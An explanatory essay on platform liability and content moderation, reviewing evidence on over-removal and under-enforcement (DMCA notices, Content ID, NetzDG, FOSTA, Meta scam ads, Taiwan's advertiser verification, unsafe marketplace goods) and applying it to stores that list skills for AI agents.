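A safe harbour with notice and takedown can lead a store to remove too little before a complaint and too much after one. Before anyone complains, the store has no legal reason to act. Once someone does, even a slightly credible complaint is enough to push the estimate above 2.5%, and a rival author can send one with almost no effort or expense. The EU's Digital Services Act gives lawful skills some protection from weak complaints by counting a notice as knowledge only if a diligent host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

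Rules that make liability depend on what a platform knows or controls also affect whether it looks for problems. In 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that moderated nothing would have been safer from liability. Congress passed Section 230 the next year, in part to remove that penalty on moderation. The Digital Services Act protects moderation more narrowly. Hosts that search for illegal material in good faith keep their safe harbour, but they must act on what they find.

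### Collateral censorship and its critics

Liability can cause over-removal through what lawyers call collateral censorship, in which a private intermediary suppresses other people's speech to avoid being held liable for it. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, takes the concept from the legal scholars Michael Meyerson and Jack Balkin and gives the example of a financial message board. If the operator is liable for defamation, it may block every allegation of corporate wrongdoing, including a whistleblower's accurate post as well as invented rumours.

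Wu argues that the special problem with holding intermediaries liable for speech is that they suppress more of it than the original speakers would. Speakers may get a reputation, revenge or satisfaction from a post, while the operator's advertising revenue hardly depends on any single post. Speakers also usually know more about whether what they wrote is true. Any liability for speech leads people to hold some of it back, and if that were the only objection, the remedy would be to change the law for everyone.

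The removal model gives the same result. If an author received the full £20 value of a useful skill and had to pay £80 for a harmful one, they would have the same stakes as society and would withdraw the skill only if the chance of harm exceeded 20%, while the store withdraws it at 2.5%. The author also knows whether the skill contains a hidden commission, which the store has to guess.

Wu also identifies two situations, both important for agents, in which the argument for immunity fails. In the first, the supposed intermediary is really the speaker. In the second, the liability is for something the intermediary itself undertook to do, as in Wu's example of an internet provider that promises to scan a customer's email for viruses and doesn't. An assistant provider whose agent spends £189 against a £150 limit looks much more like that internet provider than like the operator of a message board.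 Collateral censorship is a serious argument for protecting stores that list strangers' skills, but a weak one for protecting companies from claims about what their own agents buy.

Some critics accept that collateral censorship happens but doubt that it justifies immunity. Wu cites Susan Freiwald's argument that lost customers and bad publicity will keep platforms from blocking too much. Wu also cites Danielle Citron's view that a balanced policy may still sometimes over-deter. Wu doubts that the market can solve the problem, since users often have little choice of platform and little information about what they are missing.

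In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue more broadly against immunity. They argue that courts and legislators assumed, without much evidence, that liability would stifle innovation and that market pressure would keep platforms safe. In their view, this reasoning leaves out bad actors who can't pay damages, victims who never use the platform, and the money platforms make from user engagement. They also think automated monitoring has made prevention much more feasible than it was in the 1990s.

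Spier and Van Loo counter the fear that liability stifles innovation by citing research on medical devices by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo. It found that, on average, high liability created more demand for new technologies, as a defensive measure, than it suppressed. This is useful evidence that a chilling effect isn't inevitable, but it probably has little bearing on agent stores. Fear of being sued gives people a reason to buy a better medical device, but nobody has a similar reason to restore a free skill that a store has deleted to avoid liability.

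A white paper from ICLE, a law and economics think tank, proposes a compromise in which platforms would keep their immunity only if they took reasonable steps to curb unlawful conduct, with procedural limits to keep out weak lawsuits. Courts would then focus on the store's overall system of checks rather than the individual skill, so a store could miss one bad skill without being held liable. But uncertainty about what counts as reasonable would still lead to some over-removal.

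### How much should a platform pay?

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that connects users with safe and harmful firms. The platform charges firms for each interaction and can spend money on detecting and blocking the harmful ones. If firms can pay for all the harm they cause, harmful firms stay away and the platform needn't be liable. If they can't, making the platform liable gives it a reason to raise its fee or screen out harmful firms.

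To illustrate the formula, again with invented numbers, suppose a harmful skill author gains £12 per use and causes £40 of damage half the time. A safe author gains £8 and causes the same damage one time in ten. Harmful authors are a small minority, and no author can pay damages. Raising the fee above £8 won't help, because safe authors would leave before harmful ones, who can afford more. So the store charges £8 and has to rely on screening.

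Each use of a harmful skill costs society £8, the £20 of average damage minus the author's £12 gain. Without liability, the store earns £8 per use and has no reason to screen. If the store must pay the full £40 whenever damage occurs, it loses £12 per use on average, more than society does, and it screens too much. If it must pay £32 instead, it loses £8, the same as society. The ideal payment is again less than the full harm, though much closer to it than the £9 in the removal model.

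The gap between £32 and £9 comes largely from how much of a useful skill's value the store receives. In Hua and Spier's baseline model, the platform's fee captures everything that a safe firm gains, so the platform loses a lot by wrongly blocking one. They find that when screening sometimes blocks safe firms, the best level of platform liability stays the same or rises, because the platform becomes reluctant to screen. In Wu's collateral censorship argument, the platform loses almost nothing by blocking. A store that takes a large commission on paid skills is closer to Hua and Spier's case, and one that lists free skills is closer to Wu's.

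The formula also suggests that less screening would be needed if victims could recover more than £10 from the authors themselves. A listing would then be worth less to harmful authors than to safe ones, so a higher fee would drive the harmful ones out first. A store could increase the amount victims can recover by requiring a deposit from authors. Hua and Spier note that some screening would still be necessary, since a deposit deters harmful authors only if they expect to be caught.

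A platform's incentive to screen also depends on whether users knowingly accept the risks. On a shopping site, buyers who expect dangerous products pay less, which gives the site a reason to keep those products out. If buyers can see how well the site screens and take all the harm into account, liability is unnecessary and can make things worse. If they can't see the screening, some liability is useful even when they fully understand the risks. Agent stores seem closer to the second case, because Staufer and colleagues found little public information about agent safety, and users may choose a skill once and never approve the purchases that follow.

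The choice between strict liability and negligence may depend on whether consumers pay. In *Platform Safety*, Hua and Spier (2023) find that both rules lead to efficient precautions when the platform charges consumers. The choice matters more when network effects are strong enough to make the service free.

*Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2026) lets the supply of useful products change, whereas all these calculations hold it fixed. The paper studies platforms that list products infringing intellectual property. It finds that liability can raise or lower the platform's commission, depending on how screening affects the volume of sales. Innovation can also rise or fall, depending on how strongly the different groups on the platform attract one another. If innovation falls, the platform, the innovators, the imitators and the buyers are all worse off, although the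 paper also gives a condition under which liability raises total welfare.

The victims in that model are inventors whose work others copy, so the results apply more directly to a store full of cloned skills than to an overcharged shopper. But the risk to supply matters in both cases. If a store raises its commission to pay for better screening, some authors may stop writing useful skills, and a count of wrongful removals would not include the skills they never wrote.

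## Do platforms remove too much?

Platforms remove lawful and harmless material, especially where the law punishes them for leaving things up but not for taking them down. It is harder to establish how much they wrongly remove, because researchers usually see only the complaints, only the deletions or only the appeals. Most of the evidence comes from copyright and speech, where governments have relied on platforms the longest.

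### Copyright notices in the United States

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a service must follow notice and takedown to keep its safe harbour from liability for users' copyright infringement. The user can object with a counter notice. If the copyright owner then doesn't sue, the service can put the material back after ten to fourteen days.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examines a random sample of 1,826 of the 108 million removal requests that a public archive received over six months of 2013. The researchers and a team of law students checked the requests by hand and found that 28.4% were of questionable validity. Some didn't clearly identify the copyrighted work, and others targeted possible fair use. About one request in 25 was for material that plainly wasn't the copyrighted work. For example, one notice meant to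 protect a song by the singer Usher pointed to the film "House of Usher".

A second sample of 1,732 requests, all about Google's image search, had an even higher share of questionable requests, at 70.2%. But one person had sent more than half of the sample, and without that person's requests the share falls to 36.8%.

A critique on a University of Akron blog calls the study narrow and misleading. The criticism is partly fair, since nearly all the requests in the archive went to Google's web search, and a request that raises a fair use question may still be valid. The study also counts questionable requests, not wrongful removals. But the true share of bad requests could be higher than the study found, because the reviewers generally gave senders the benefit of the doubt when the material had already disappeared (26% of the main sample), and Google withheld some requests that it had rejected.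 Google helped fund the research but had no say in the methods or results.

The study's interviews covered nearly three dozen services and notice senders. Most of the services received few notices, had people read them, and thought the system worked reasonably well. But most also said that they removed material when they were unsure, and four removed everything they received a notice about. Unequal penalties explain these removals. One service described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". A service that loses its safe harbour can owe up to $150,000 per infringed work, while the sender of a false notice owes only the damages that someone can prove in court.

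Counter notices did little to correct this. Only one respondent received more than a handful a year, and some services that handled thousands of notices received none. A user who sends a counter notice must give their name and address to the other side and risk a lawsuit. Some services take material down within minutes, but even a user with a perfect case waits at least ten days to get it back.

The volume has since grown enormously. Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, many of them for pages Google had never indexed. Joe Karaganis, who co-wrote the 2016 study, told the same outlet in *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* that human senders make more mistakes on average than automated ones. In his view, the trouble with automation is that it produces too many notices for people to review properly.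 AI could now review them cheaply for services that have a reason to pay for it.

### YouTube's automated claims

YouTube's Content ID system checks for copyrighted material without needing a notice. Copyright owners supply reference recordings, and the system compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it can block the video, track its audience or collect its advertising revenue, depending on what the owner chose in advance.

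YouTube's Content ID processed 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Copyright owners chose to take the video's revenue in more than 90% of cases, so a mistaken claim typically costs the uploader income but leaves the video online. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51%. They won 67% of those disputes, about 8.7 million, which is 0.35% of all claims.

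Neither percentage measures how often claims are wrong. Many uploaders never dispute a wrong claim, perhaps because the video earns almost nothing or they fear a copyright strike. Those who do dispute probably have better cases than those who don't. An uploader can also win without showing that the claim was wrong. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a dispute counts as resolved for the uploader if the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days.

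A better test is to upload music whose legal status is already known. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports such a test with 790 private videos of classical music. Nobody should have been able to claim these videos, because the compositions were out of copyright and the recordings had open licences that YouTube's policy excludes from Content ID. Content ID flagged 359 (45.4%).

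It identified the right composition in 92.6% of its flags, but attached every one of those flags to the wrong recording. For example, it might mistake a 1960s performance of a Bach suite for someone else's 2010 version.

The test does not show that 45% of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims are mistaken, because classical music is close to a worst case, with many musicians recording the same notes. The uploads also date from late 2023. Still, the test shows that a system can recognise material accurately but enforce the rules badly. The same audit found that Content ID missed 45% of 4,000 protected recordings, partly because many smaller labels may not have their music in the database. Making the matching stricter or more lenient would not fix both problems.

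YouTube's figures also suggest that a removal form open to anyone attracts more abuse. Only 7,626 approved rights holders can use Content ID, and YouTube can withdraw their access. Anyone can use the ordinary removal form, and YouTube's reviewers thought that more than 6% of the requests sent that way in 2025 probably involved a false claim of ownership. TorrentFreak reports that this rate of attempted abuse was over ten times the rate across YouTube's other copyright tools. The risk of losing access presumably makes rights holders more careful, although YouTube also picks established companies that would probably send fewer false claims anyway.

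### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took effect in 2017. It gave large social networks 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts after a complaint, and usually seven days for less obvious ones. Companies faced fines of up to €50 million for systematically failing to comply, but none for removing lawful posts. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of the law in 2024.

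*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), a report by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, examined several thousand deleted comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful, depending on the country and platform. The German figures were the highest, at 99.7% on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube, according to Reason (2024).

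These numbers are much weaker evidence against the NetzDG than they look. Leuzinger notes that media organisations and politicians ran the pages, and The Future of Free Speech acknowledges that the people running the pages and channels may have deleted comments themselves. A newspaper can reasonably delete a lawful comment that is spam or abuse. At least 87.5% of the deleted comments in Sweden were also lawful, although Sweden had no comparable law with a 24-hour deadline and fines of that size.

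The figures also leave out the comments that stayed up. Suppose a page receives 10,000 comments, nearly all lawful, and its moderators delete 300, of which 297 are lawful. Then 99% of the deleted comments are lawful, but about 97% of all the lawful comments are still up.

The companies' own early reports suggest some restraint. In the first half of 2018, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter each removed less than a third of the items that people reported under the law. But those reports don't cover everything the companies deleted under their own rules, and a company worried about fines might well tighten those rules first.

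The law also seems to have done some good. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) found that posts by followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany became less hateful after the law came in. Anti-refugee hate crimes also fell more in places with more exposure to far-right social media, by about one percentage point for each standard deviation of exposure. Jiménez Durán and colleagues attribute the fall in hate crimes partly to perpetrators finding it harder to coordinate, since attitudes towards refugees didn't change.

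A 1% effect is small, but these are serious crimes, and preventing some of them could justify losing some lawful posts. The study doesn't count the lawful posts lost, so it doesn't show whether the trade was worthwhile. Use of the moderated platforms went up, which is some evidence that the law didn't drive ordinary users away. Two of the researchers, Müller and Schwarz, still recommend clear, narrow rules based on existing law. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025), they also suggest that language models could soften hateful wording, which might distort debate less than deleting posts.

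### Services that closed because of FOSTA

A platform can also avoid liability by closing an entire service. FOSTA, a 2018 US law against online sex trafficking, removed part of platforms' immunity under Section 230. It also made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to run a website with the intent to "promote or facilitate" prostitution.

Craigslist closed its American personals section in March 2018, within days of the Senate vote on FOSTA and before the president signed the bill. It said it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums connected with sex work at about the same time, and some small dating sites shut down. Federal authorities seized Backpage, the best-known target, under older laws shortly before FOSTA was signed, though it is often counted among these closures.

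The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once by March 2021. The services closed because of what the law might mean, not because of enforcement against similar sites. In 2023, five years after the personals section closed, a federal appeals court read the provision narrowly, as covering people who aid and abet prostitution.

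The evidence that FOSTA caused the closures is mainly their timing and the companies' explanations. Nobody knows what share of the lost personal ads was unlawful, but most were presumably from people looking for a date. Craigslist ran the ads for free, so it stood to lose little by closing the section compared with facing a criminal case. An agent store that lists skills for free could remove every skill that handles payments for the same reason.

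### Censorship lists in China

Chinese rules from 2000 require internet companies to keep out broad categories of material, such as anything that harms the nation's honour or disturbs social order. Officials send instructions about particular events, but they don't publish a complete list of banned words. A company that misses something can lose its licence, so companies write their own lists.

Rebecca MacKinnon, a researcher on internet freedom, tested 15 Chinese blog hosts in 2008 by posting the same kinds of politically sensitive material on each. The strictest host blocked or deleted more than half of the posts, and the most lenient let almost everything through. In 2017 Jeffrey Knockel, Lotus Ruan and Masashi Crete-Nishihata of the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto published a larger study of over 180,000 blocked keywords from more than 200 mobile games. Lists from the same developer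 or publisher tended to be similar, but the researchers found no sign that a central or provincial authority was writing them.

If officials had one standard in mind, companies with very different lists of blocked words can't all have matched it. Heavy penalties give companies a reason to add words when in doubt. But the differences don't prove that the average company blocks too much by the government's own standard, since some companies evidently block less than their rivals and hope that nobody notices. By most outside standards, excessive blocking is a much larger problem, because the government wants companies to suppress a great deal of harmless speech.

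China's May 2026 policy on agents creates part of the same situation because it leaves "platform governance" undefined, though so far there are no fines. One store could easily accept a developer's skill while another rejects it, and neither could cite the rule that explains the difference.

### What appeal figures can show

Under the DSA, internal complaints are free, users have at least six months to make them, and the platform may not decide them using software alone. Decisions by outside dispute bodies don't bind the platform.

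The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions with the platforms themselves since 2024, and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and ruled against the platform in 52% of the cases they closed. Some rulings in users' favour are defaults. Appeals Centre Europe, for instance, can decide for the user when a platform doesn't send it the disputed content.

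It is tempting to read the 30% as meaning that platforms get three decisions in ten wrong. But people choose which decisions to appeal. Here are two invented platforms that each remove a million posts and handle every appeal perfectly:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 20,000 (2%) | 300,000 (30%) |
| Share of wrongful removals that users appeal | 15% | 1% |
| Share of correct removals that users appeal | About 0.7% | 1% |
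| Appeals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reversals | 3,000 (30%) | 3,000 (30%) |

The two platforms have identical appeal figures, although Platform B makes fifteen times as many mistakes. Real platforms also make mistakes on appeal. They may uphold a bad decision, or reverse a good one because that is quicker than arguing.

To find the real error rate, an independent reviewer would have to check a random sample of all the platform's decisions, including the ones nobody appealed. Appeal figures are still useful. Fifty million reversals is a lot of mistakes even if it is a small fraction of all decisions, and a sudden rise in reversals in one category can show that a new filter isn't working.

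### Meta's commitments

Some users give up before they complete a report or an appeal. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content, partly through confusing designs that put people off. It also thought that users who appealed couldn't properly explain why or provide evidence. Meta denied breaking the law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*.

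On 30 November 2026 the Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding and gave it four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). People will be able to reach the reporting form within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20. They will choose a common category such as fraud and will no longer have to give a legal explanation. People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026).

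These changes are sensible, but they cover only how complaints come in. Stroebele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that wrongful account bans are a large problem and that Meta seems to handle appeals automatically too. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored had documented more than 700 cases of online censorship across Europe in 2026, told her that Meta should explain who will examine the new evidence. Dimitratou also wants the Commission to press Meta for clear deadlines for lifting unjustified bans.

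The commitments could increase over-removal. Shorter forms will bring in more valid reports and more bad ones, and Meta still risks more by ignoring a valid report than by acting on a bad one. The text box could offset this only if a person with enough time reads what is written in it.

### Delisted skills and interrupted agents

Researchers haven't been able to vary these legal features one at a time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to over-removal. The evidence is strongest for one-sided penalties, because American services said these penalties were why they removed material when in doubt. Vague rules seem to matter most when combined with heavy penalties, as they were under FOSTA and in China. The evidence is weakest for short deadlines, because the German studies don't isolate their effect, though it makes sense that a moderator with 24 hours will check less carefully.

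Notices that are easy to send cause wrongful removals only if the platform acts on them without checking. Weak appeals leave wrongful removals in place and make it harder to find out how common they are, but they don't cause the original mistake.

For agents, the closest parallel to a deleted post is a delisted skill. Suppose a developer writes a skill that finds and buys cheap train tickets, and a rival reports it as fraudulent. If the store can be fined for keeping bad skills but not for removing good ones, it will probably delist the skill that day. A developer who is told only that the skill showed "unsafe behaviour" can't tell what to fix or dispute. By the time someone reads the appeal two weeks later, most users may have switched to the rival's skill. False alarms from the store's own scanner can do the same damage.

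In the EU, the developer could use the DSA's complaints system if the store is large enough for those duties to apply. This would help little unless the store's answer identified the rule and the instruction or behaviour that broke it. If the fault is minor, the store could also ask the developer to correct it before the store delists the skill, since changing a line of instructions may take only minutes. If the skill appears to be stealing passwords, the store should suspend it first and hear the appeal quickly afterwards. The store should also penalise people who repeatedly send false reports.

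The user's problem is more urgent. Suppose the agent has bought a non-refundable outbound ticket for £60 when the assistant provider's monitoring system wrongly flags possible fraud and suspends the agent. The user has no return ticket, and the return fare rises by £25 during the suspension. An appeal that succeeds ten days later is no use for this trip. The DSA's appeal rights probably don't help either, because they cover restrictions on users' posts or accounts, and here the provider's own system interrupted a purchase.

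A useful remedy would have to work within minutes. The provider could show the user what the agent has already bought and why it stopped, and ask whether to buy the return ticket. Content moderators rarely have this option, because the person who posts something isn't usually the one it might hurt. With a purchase, the person at risk is often the user, who can approve it. The user's approval wouldn't be enough if the agent were sending threatening messages to someone else, or if a criminal had taken over the account.

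Asking the user also costs the provider very little, but the provider may not ask if it has to refund bad purchases and pays nothing for stopping good ones by mistake. Making it cover the extra £25 would give it a reason to ask first.

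## Do platforms enforce too little?

Platforms leave up a lot of material that breaks the law or their own rules, particularly when they earn money from it and someone else bears the loss. The best evidence concerns scam advertisements and unsafe goods, with less on app stores. As with over-removal, nobody has a reliable count of the total. Researchers and regulators mostly have leaked internal estimates, or tests in which they sought out violations, and neither gives an overall failure rate.

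### Scam ads on Facebook and Instagram

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta had broken the DSA by failing to protect users from scam ads. Millions of these ads generated billions of impressions in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). One common kind shows an AI-generated celebrity who supposedly got rich from an investment, and sends people to a fraudulent page that asks for payment details.

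The Commission thinks Meta's yearly risk assessments didn't properly examine scammers' recurring tactics, although the risk stayed much the same over the first four reports. It also faults Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and for giving users poor tools to report scam ads. It wants Meta to check who its advertisers are, train its reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks.

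These findings are preliminary. Meta can inspect the file and reply, and it "firmly" rejects the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The DSA's maximum fine, 6% of revenue, would be about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue of just over $200 billion. The two DSA fines so far have been far smaller, at €120 million for X and €200 million for the marketplace Temu, according to Stanciuc's *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2026).

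Reuters' reporting from late 2025, based on internal Meta documents and collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, helps explain why so many scam ads got through. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, a category that includes illegal casinos and banned medical products. A narrower estimate puts Meta's revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion a year.

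Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He also said the documents presented a selective view and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If those systems accurately rated 100 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudulent, Meta would ban none of them, even though about 90 would be fraudsters. In the removal model from earlier, a platform that earns £1 from an advertiser and loses £1 by banning an honest one would choose a 95% threshold only if keeping a fraudster cost it about £1.11. Even if banning an honest advertiser cost it £50, the threshold would imply that keeping a fraudster cost it less than £4, which is presumably much less than the victims lose.

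A high threshold for bans is easier to defend if the platform takes milder action against advertisers who fall below it. Meta charged likely scammers more in its ad auctions, and Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue afterwards. But a suspect ad that still won its auction ran as normal, and Meta earned more from it.

According to the documents, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam ads, but earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried higher legal risk. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said this number came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

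Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that it could have removed many more scams if it had chosen to. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's China revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg hadn't ordered its closure.

Part of the trouble in China came from a safeguard against over-removal. Under a policy that Meta called "mistake prevention", ads bought through its large agency partners stayed up after automated systems flagged them, until a person had reviewed them. The review could take days, during which scammers could reach many people. This delay is a good reason for an agent store to suspend a skill suspected of theft before the appeal.

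### Reports that go nowhere

Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that users were submitting about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. The company hoped to reduce this to 75%.

More recent results are less dramatic but still poor. *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), from BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, covers 893 notices that consumer groups in 13 countries sent to Meta, TikTok and Google between December 2025 and March 2026 about ads they considered fraudulent. The platforms took down 27% of the ads after the notice, rejected 33% of the notices and ignored 19%. In the remaining 21% of cases, the ad had gone before anyone reviewed it. Meta rejected 43% of the 503 notices it received. The groups decided for themselves what counted as fraud, so some of the rejections may have been right. Google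 received only 30 notices, too few for a useful comparison.

Google and Meta rejected the complaint, according to Dawn's *Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints*. Google said it blocks over 99% of violating ads before they run, and Meta said it removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. These percentages are limited evidence of how much the platforms miss. Meta's 92% is a share of the ads it removed, so scam ads that nobody catches don't lower it.

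Platforms sometimes enforce too little because their rules don't cover the harm. When police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". An agent store would have similar trouble with the warranty skill.

In other cases the platform already has the information it needs. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that advertisers without the necessary authorisation ran 1,052 ads for currency trading and certain complex investments on Meta's platforms in one week of November 2025. Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026) reported that 56% of these ads came from advertisers the FCA had already flagged to Meta. Meta said it acts on the vast majority of reports within days. A platform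 shouldn't need advanced technology to stop an advertiser that a regulator has named, although a banned advertiser can return with a new account if nobody checks who is opening it.

### What compulsory verification did in Taiwan

Advertiser verification makes it harder for removed advertisers to come back, because advertisers have to prove their identity before their ads can run. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that it could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue from having to block some advertisers. According to the documents, Meta could introduce verification in any country within six weeks, but chose to wait until lawmakers forced it to. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation, and said verification was "not a silver bullet".

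Taiwan made waiting too expensive. In 2024 its regulators required large platforms to verify all their advertisers, and told Meta it would owe $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company complied. Figures in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026) show a huge fall in the scam ads that the government detects on advertising platforms:

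| Type of ad | Detected per week at the 2024 peak | Weekly average in June 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk financial and investment ads | 77,484 | About 388 | 99% |
| Ads impersonating someone | 38,139 | About 670 | 98% |

Comparing a peak with an average exaggerates the improvement, though not by enough to explain most of it. A bigger problem is that Taiwan did several things at once. It scanned for scams with its own AI system, opened a public reporting site and made platforms remove reported fraud within 24 hours. It enforced the deadline strictly, and the Taipei Times (2025) reported that Meta was fined even though it had removed 95% of the ads in question on time. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it, so verification alone may explain much less than the 99%. Counts based on Meta's public ad library can also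 make the company look better than it is, since it has deleted scam ads there that it expected regulators to search for.

Some of the fraud moved to other countries. Advertisers on Meta can target several markets at once, and when Taiwan's rules blocked an unverified ad there, Meta's system showed it more often in the other markets. Meta's staff wrote that the revenue had moved to those countries and that the harm would move too. In November 2025, Horwitz tested the system with ads that promised returns of 10% a week. Meta blocked him from targeting Taiwan or Singapore, but the ads reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

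Fraud also moved to parts of the platforms that advertiser checks don't cover. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, describes scammers who attract buyers with ordinary Threads posts about cheap farm produce and fan merchandise. In *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan*, Yang (2025) relays a warning that scammers are turning to private messages and impersonating acquaintances. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs asked platforms for real-time alerts on private messages and friend requests. The fall in fraudulent ads is probably a real achievement, but total fraud will have fallen by less.

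A small experiment by Reuters suggests that the penalty matters as much as the technology. A reporter submitted the same suspicious investment ad in Britain and Australia without declaring that it was for financial services. Meta faced no fine for running scam ads in Britain, while in Australia it faced fines of up to A$50 million for failing to detect them. Meta ran the ad in Britain but blocked it in Australia and asked for proof of authorisation. One ad can't prove much, but Meta evidently had a working check that it wasn't using in Britain.

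Platforms are increasingly verifying advertisers without a legal mandate. Google's *Continued investment in measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK* credits checks on financial advertisers with a "pronounced decline" in reports of scam ads, though it gives no figure. Meta (2026) wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. It says the remaining 10% will come from low-risk businesses such as ice cream shops. Leaving such businesses unverified may be sensible, but share of revenue is an odd measure of safety because the last 10% could include thousands of small scammers.

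Verified advertisers can also be a problem. In Taiwan, they still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones. In China, scammers can rent accounts from agencies or submit AI-generated documents.

### Unsafe goods on marketplaces

Regulators have to buy toys and test them for toxic chemicals because parents who buy a toxic toy usually don't find out, whereas people who lose money to an investment scam usually do.

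In 2025 the French consumer authority bought more than 600 products anonymously from seven foreign marketplaces. Retail Insight Network reports that 75% broke the rules and that 46% were also dangerous, with risks including choking, electric shock and fire. An EU customs operation inspected 20,000 toys and small electronic devices from outside the EU. According to BAVG, Austria's consumer health office, more than half failed to meet EU standards, and laboratories classified 84% of the products they tested as dangerous.

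The French inspectors concentrated on risky categories such as toys and costume jewellery, and most of the faults they found involved labels. The customs laboratories tested only selected products. These numbers therefore do not show that three-quarters of everything on the marketplaces is illegal.

The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Enforcement of e-commerce articles* (2026) is more useful because it compares kinds of shop. It covers 139 toys, pieces of jewellery, electronic goods and soft plastic items. Illegal levels of chemicals were found in 64% of the items from marketplaces, 72% of those from drop-shipping stores (which take orders for goods that someone else sends) and 26% of those from classic online shops. The sample is small, but the gap is large. One plausible explanation is that classic shops choose and buy their own stock, so they have more reason to ask what is in it.

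All the sellers removed the faulty products once the Swedish agency told them the results. Removal was evidently easy, and the hard part was paying for testing. That expense is no excuse when a regulator has already tested the product. The EU publishes alerts about dangerous products on its Safety Gate site, and the European Commission's *Resumen informe UE SWEEP 2025* explains that marketplaces must make reasonable efforts to check listings against them at random. The Swedish agency found that products on the alert list were largely still available.

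Border checks can't make up for this. Small parcels made up 97% of shipments in 2025, and the European Commission (2026) says customs officers can't control them adequately with traditional methods. In 2024, officers refused an average of 13 items per million because of safety or other legal problems.

The Commission imposed the largest DSA fine so far, €200 million, on Temu on 28 May 2026. Mystery shoppers had found baby toys with high levels of chemicals and small detachable parts, and chargers that failed basic safety tests, according to Insurance Journal's *Temu Fined €200 Million by EU Over Dangerous Toys, Chargers* (2026). Temu said it was considering all its options.

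The fine was for a poor risk assessment, though, not for the toys themselves. Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that Temu relied on general information about online shopping when it should have used evidence about its own service, and seriously underestimated how often buyers would meet illegal products. The DSA bans general monitoring duties, but a very large agent store would still have to find out roughly how bad its own catalogue is. It could do that by testing a random sample of skills every month. It would also have to look at what it promotes, since the Commission blamed Temu's recommendation system for helping to spread illegal goods.

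### Apps that undress people

App stores are a closer model for agent stores because Apple and Google check apps before listing them. Both companies have still approved "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Google's policy bans apps that claim to undress people, and Apple's rules forbid overtly sexual material.

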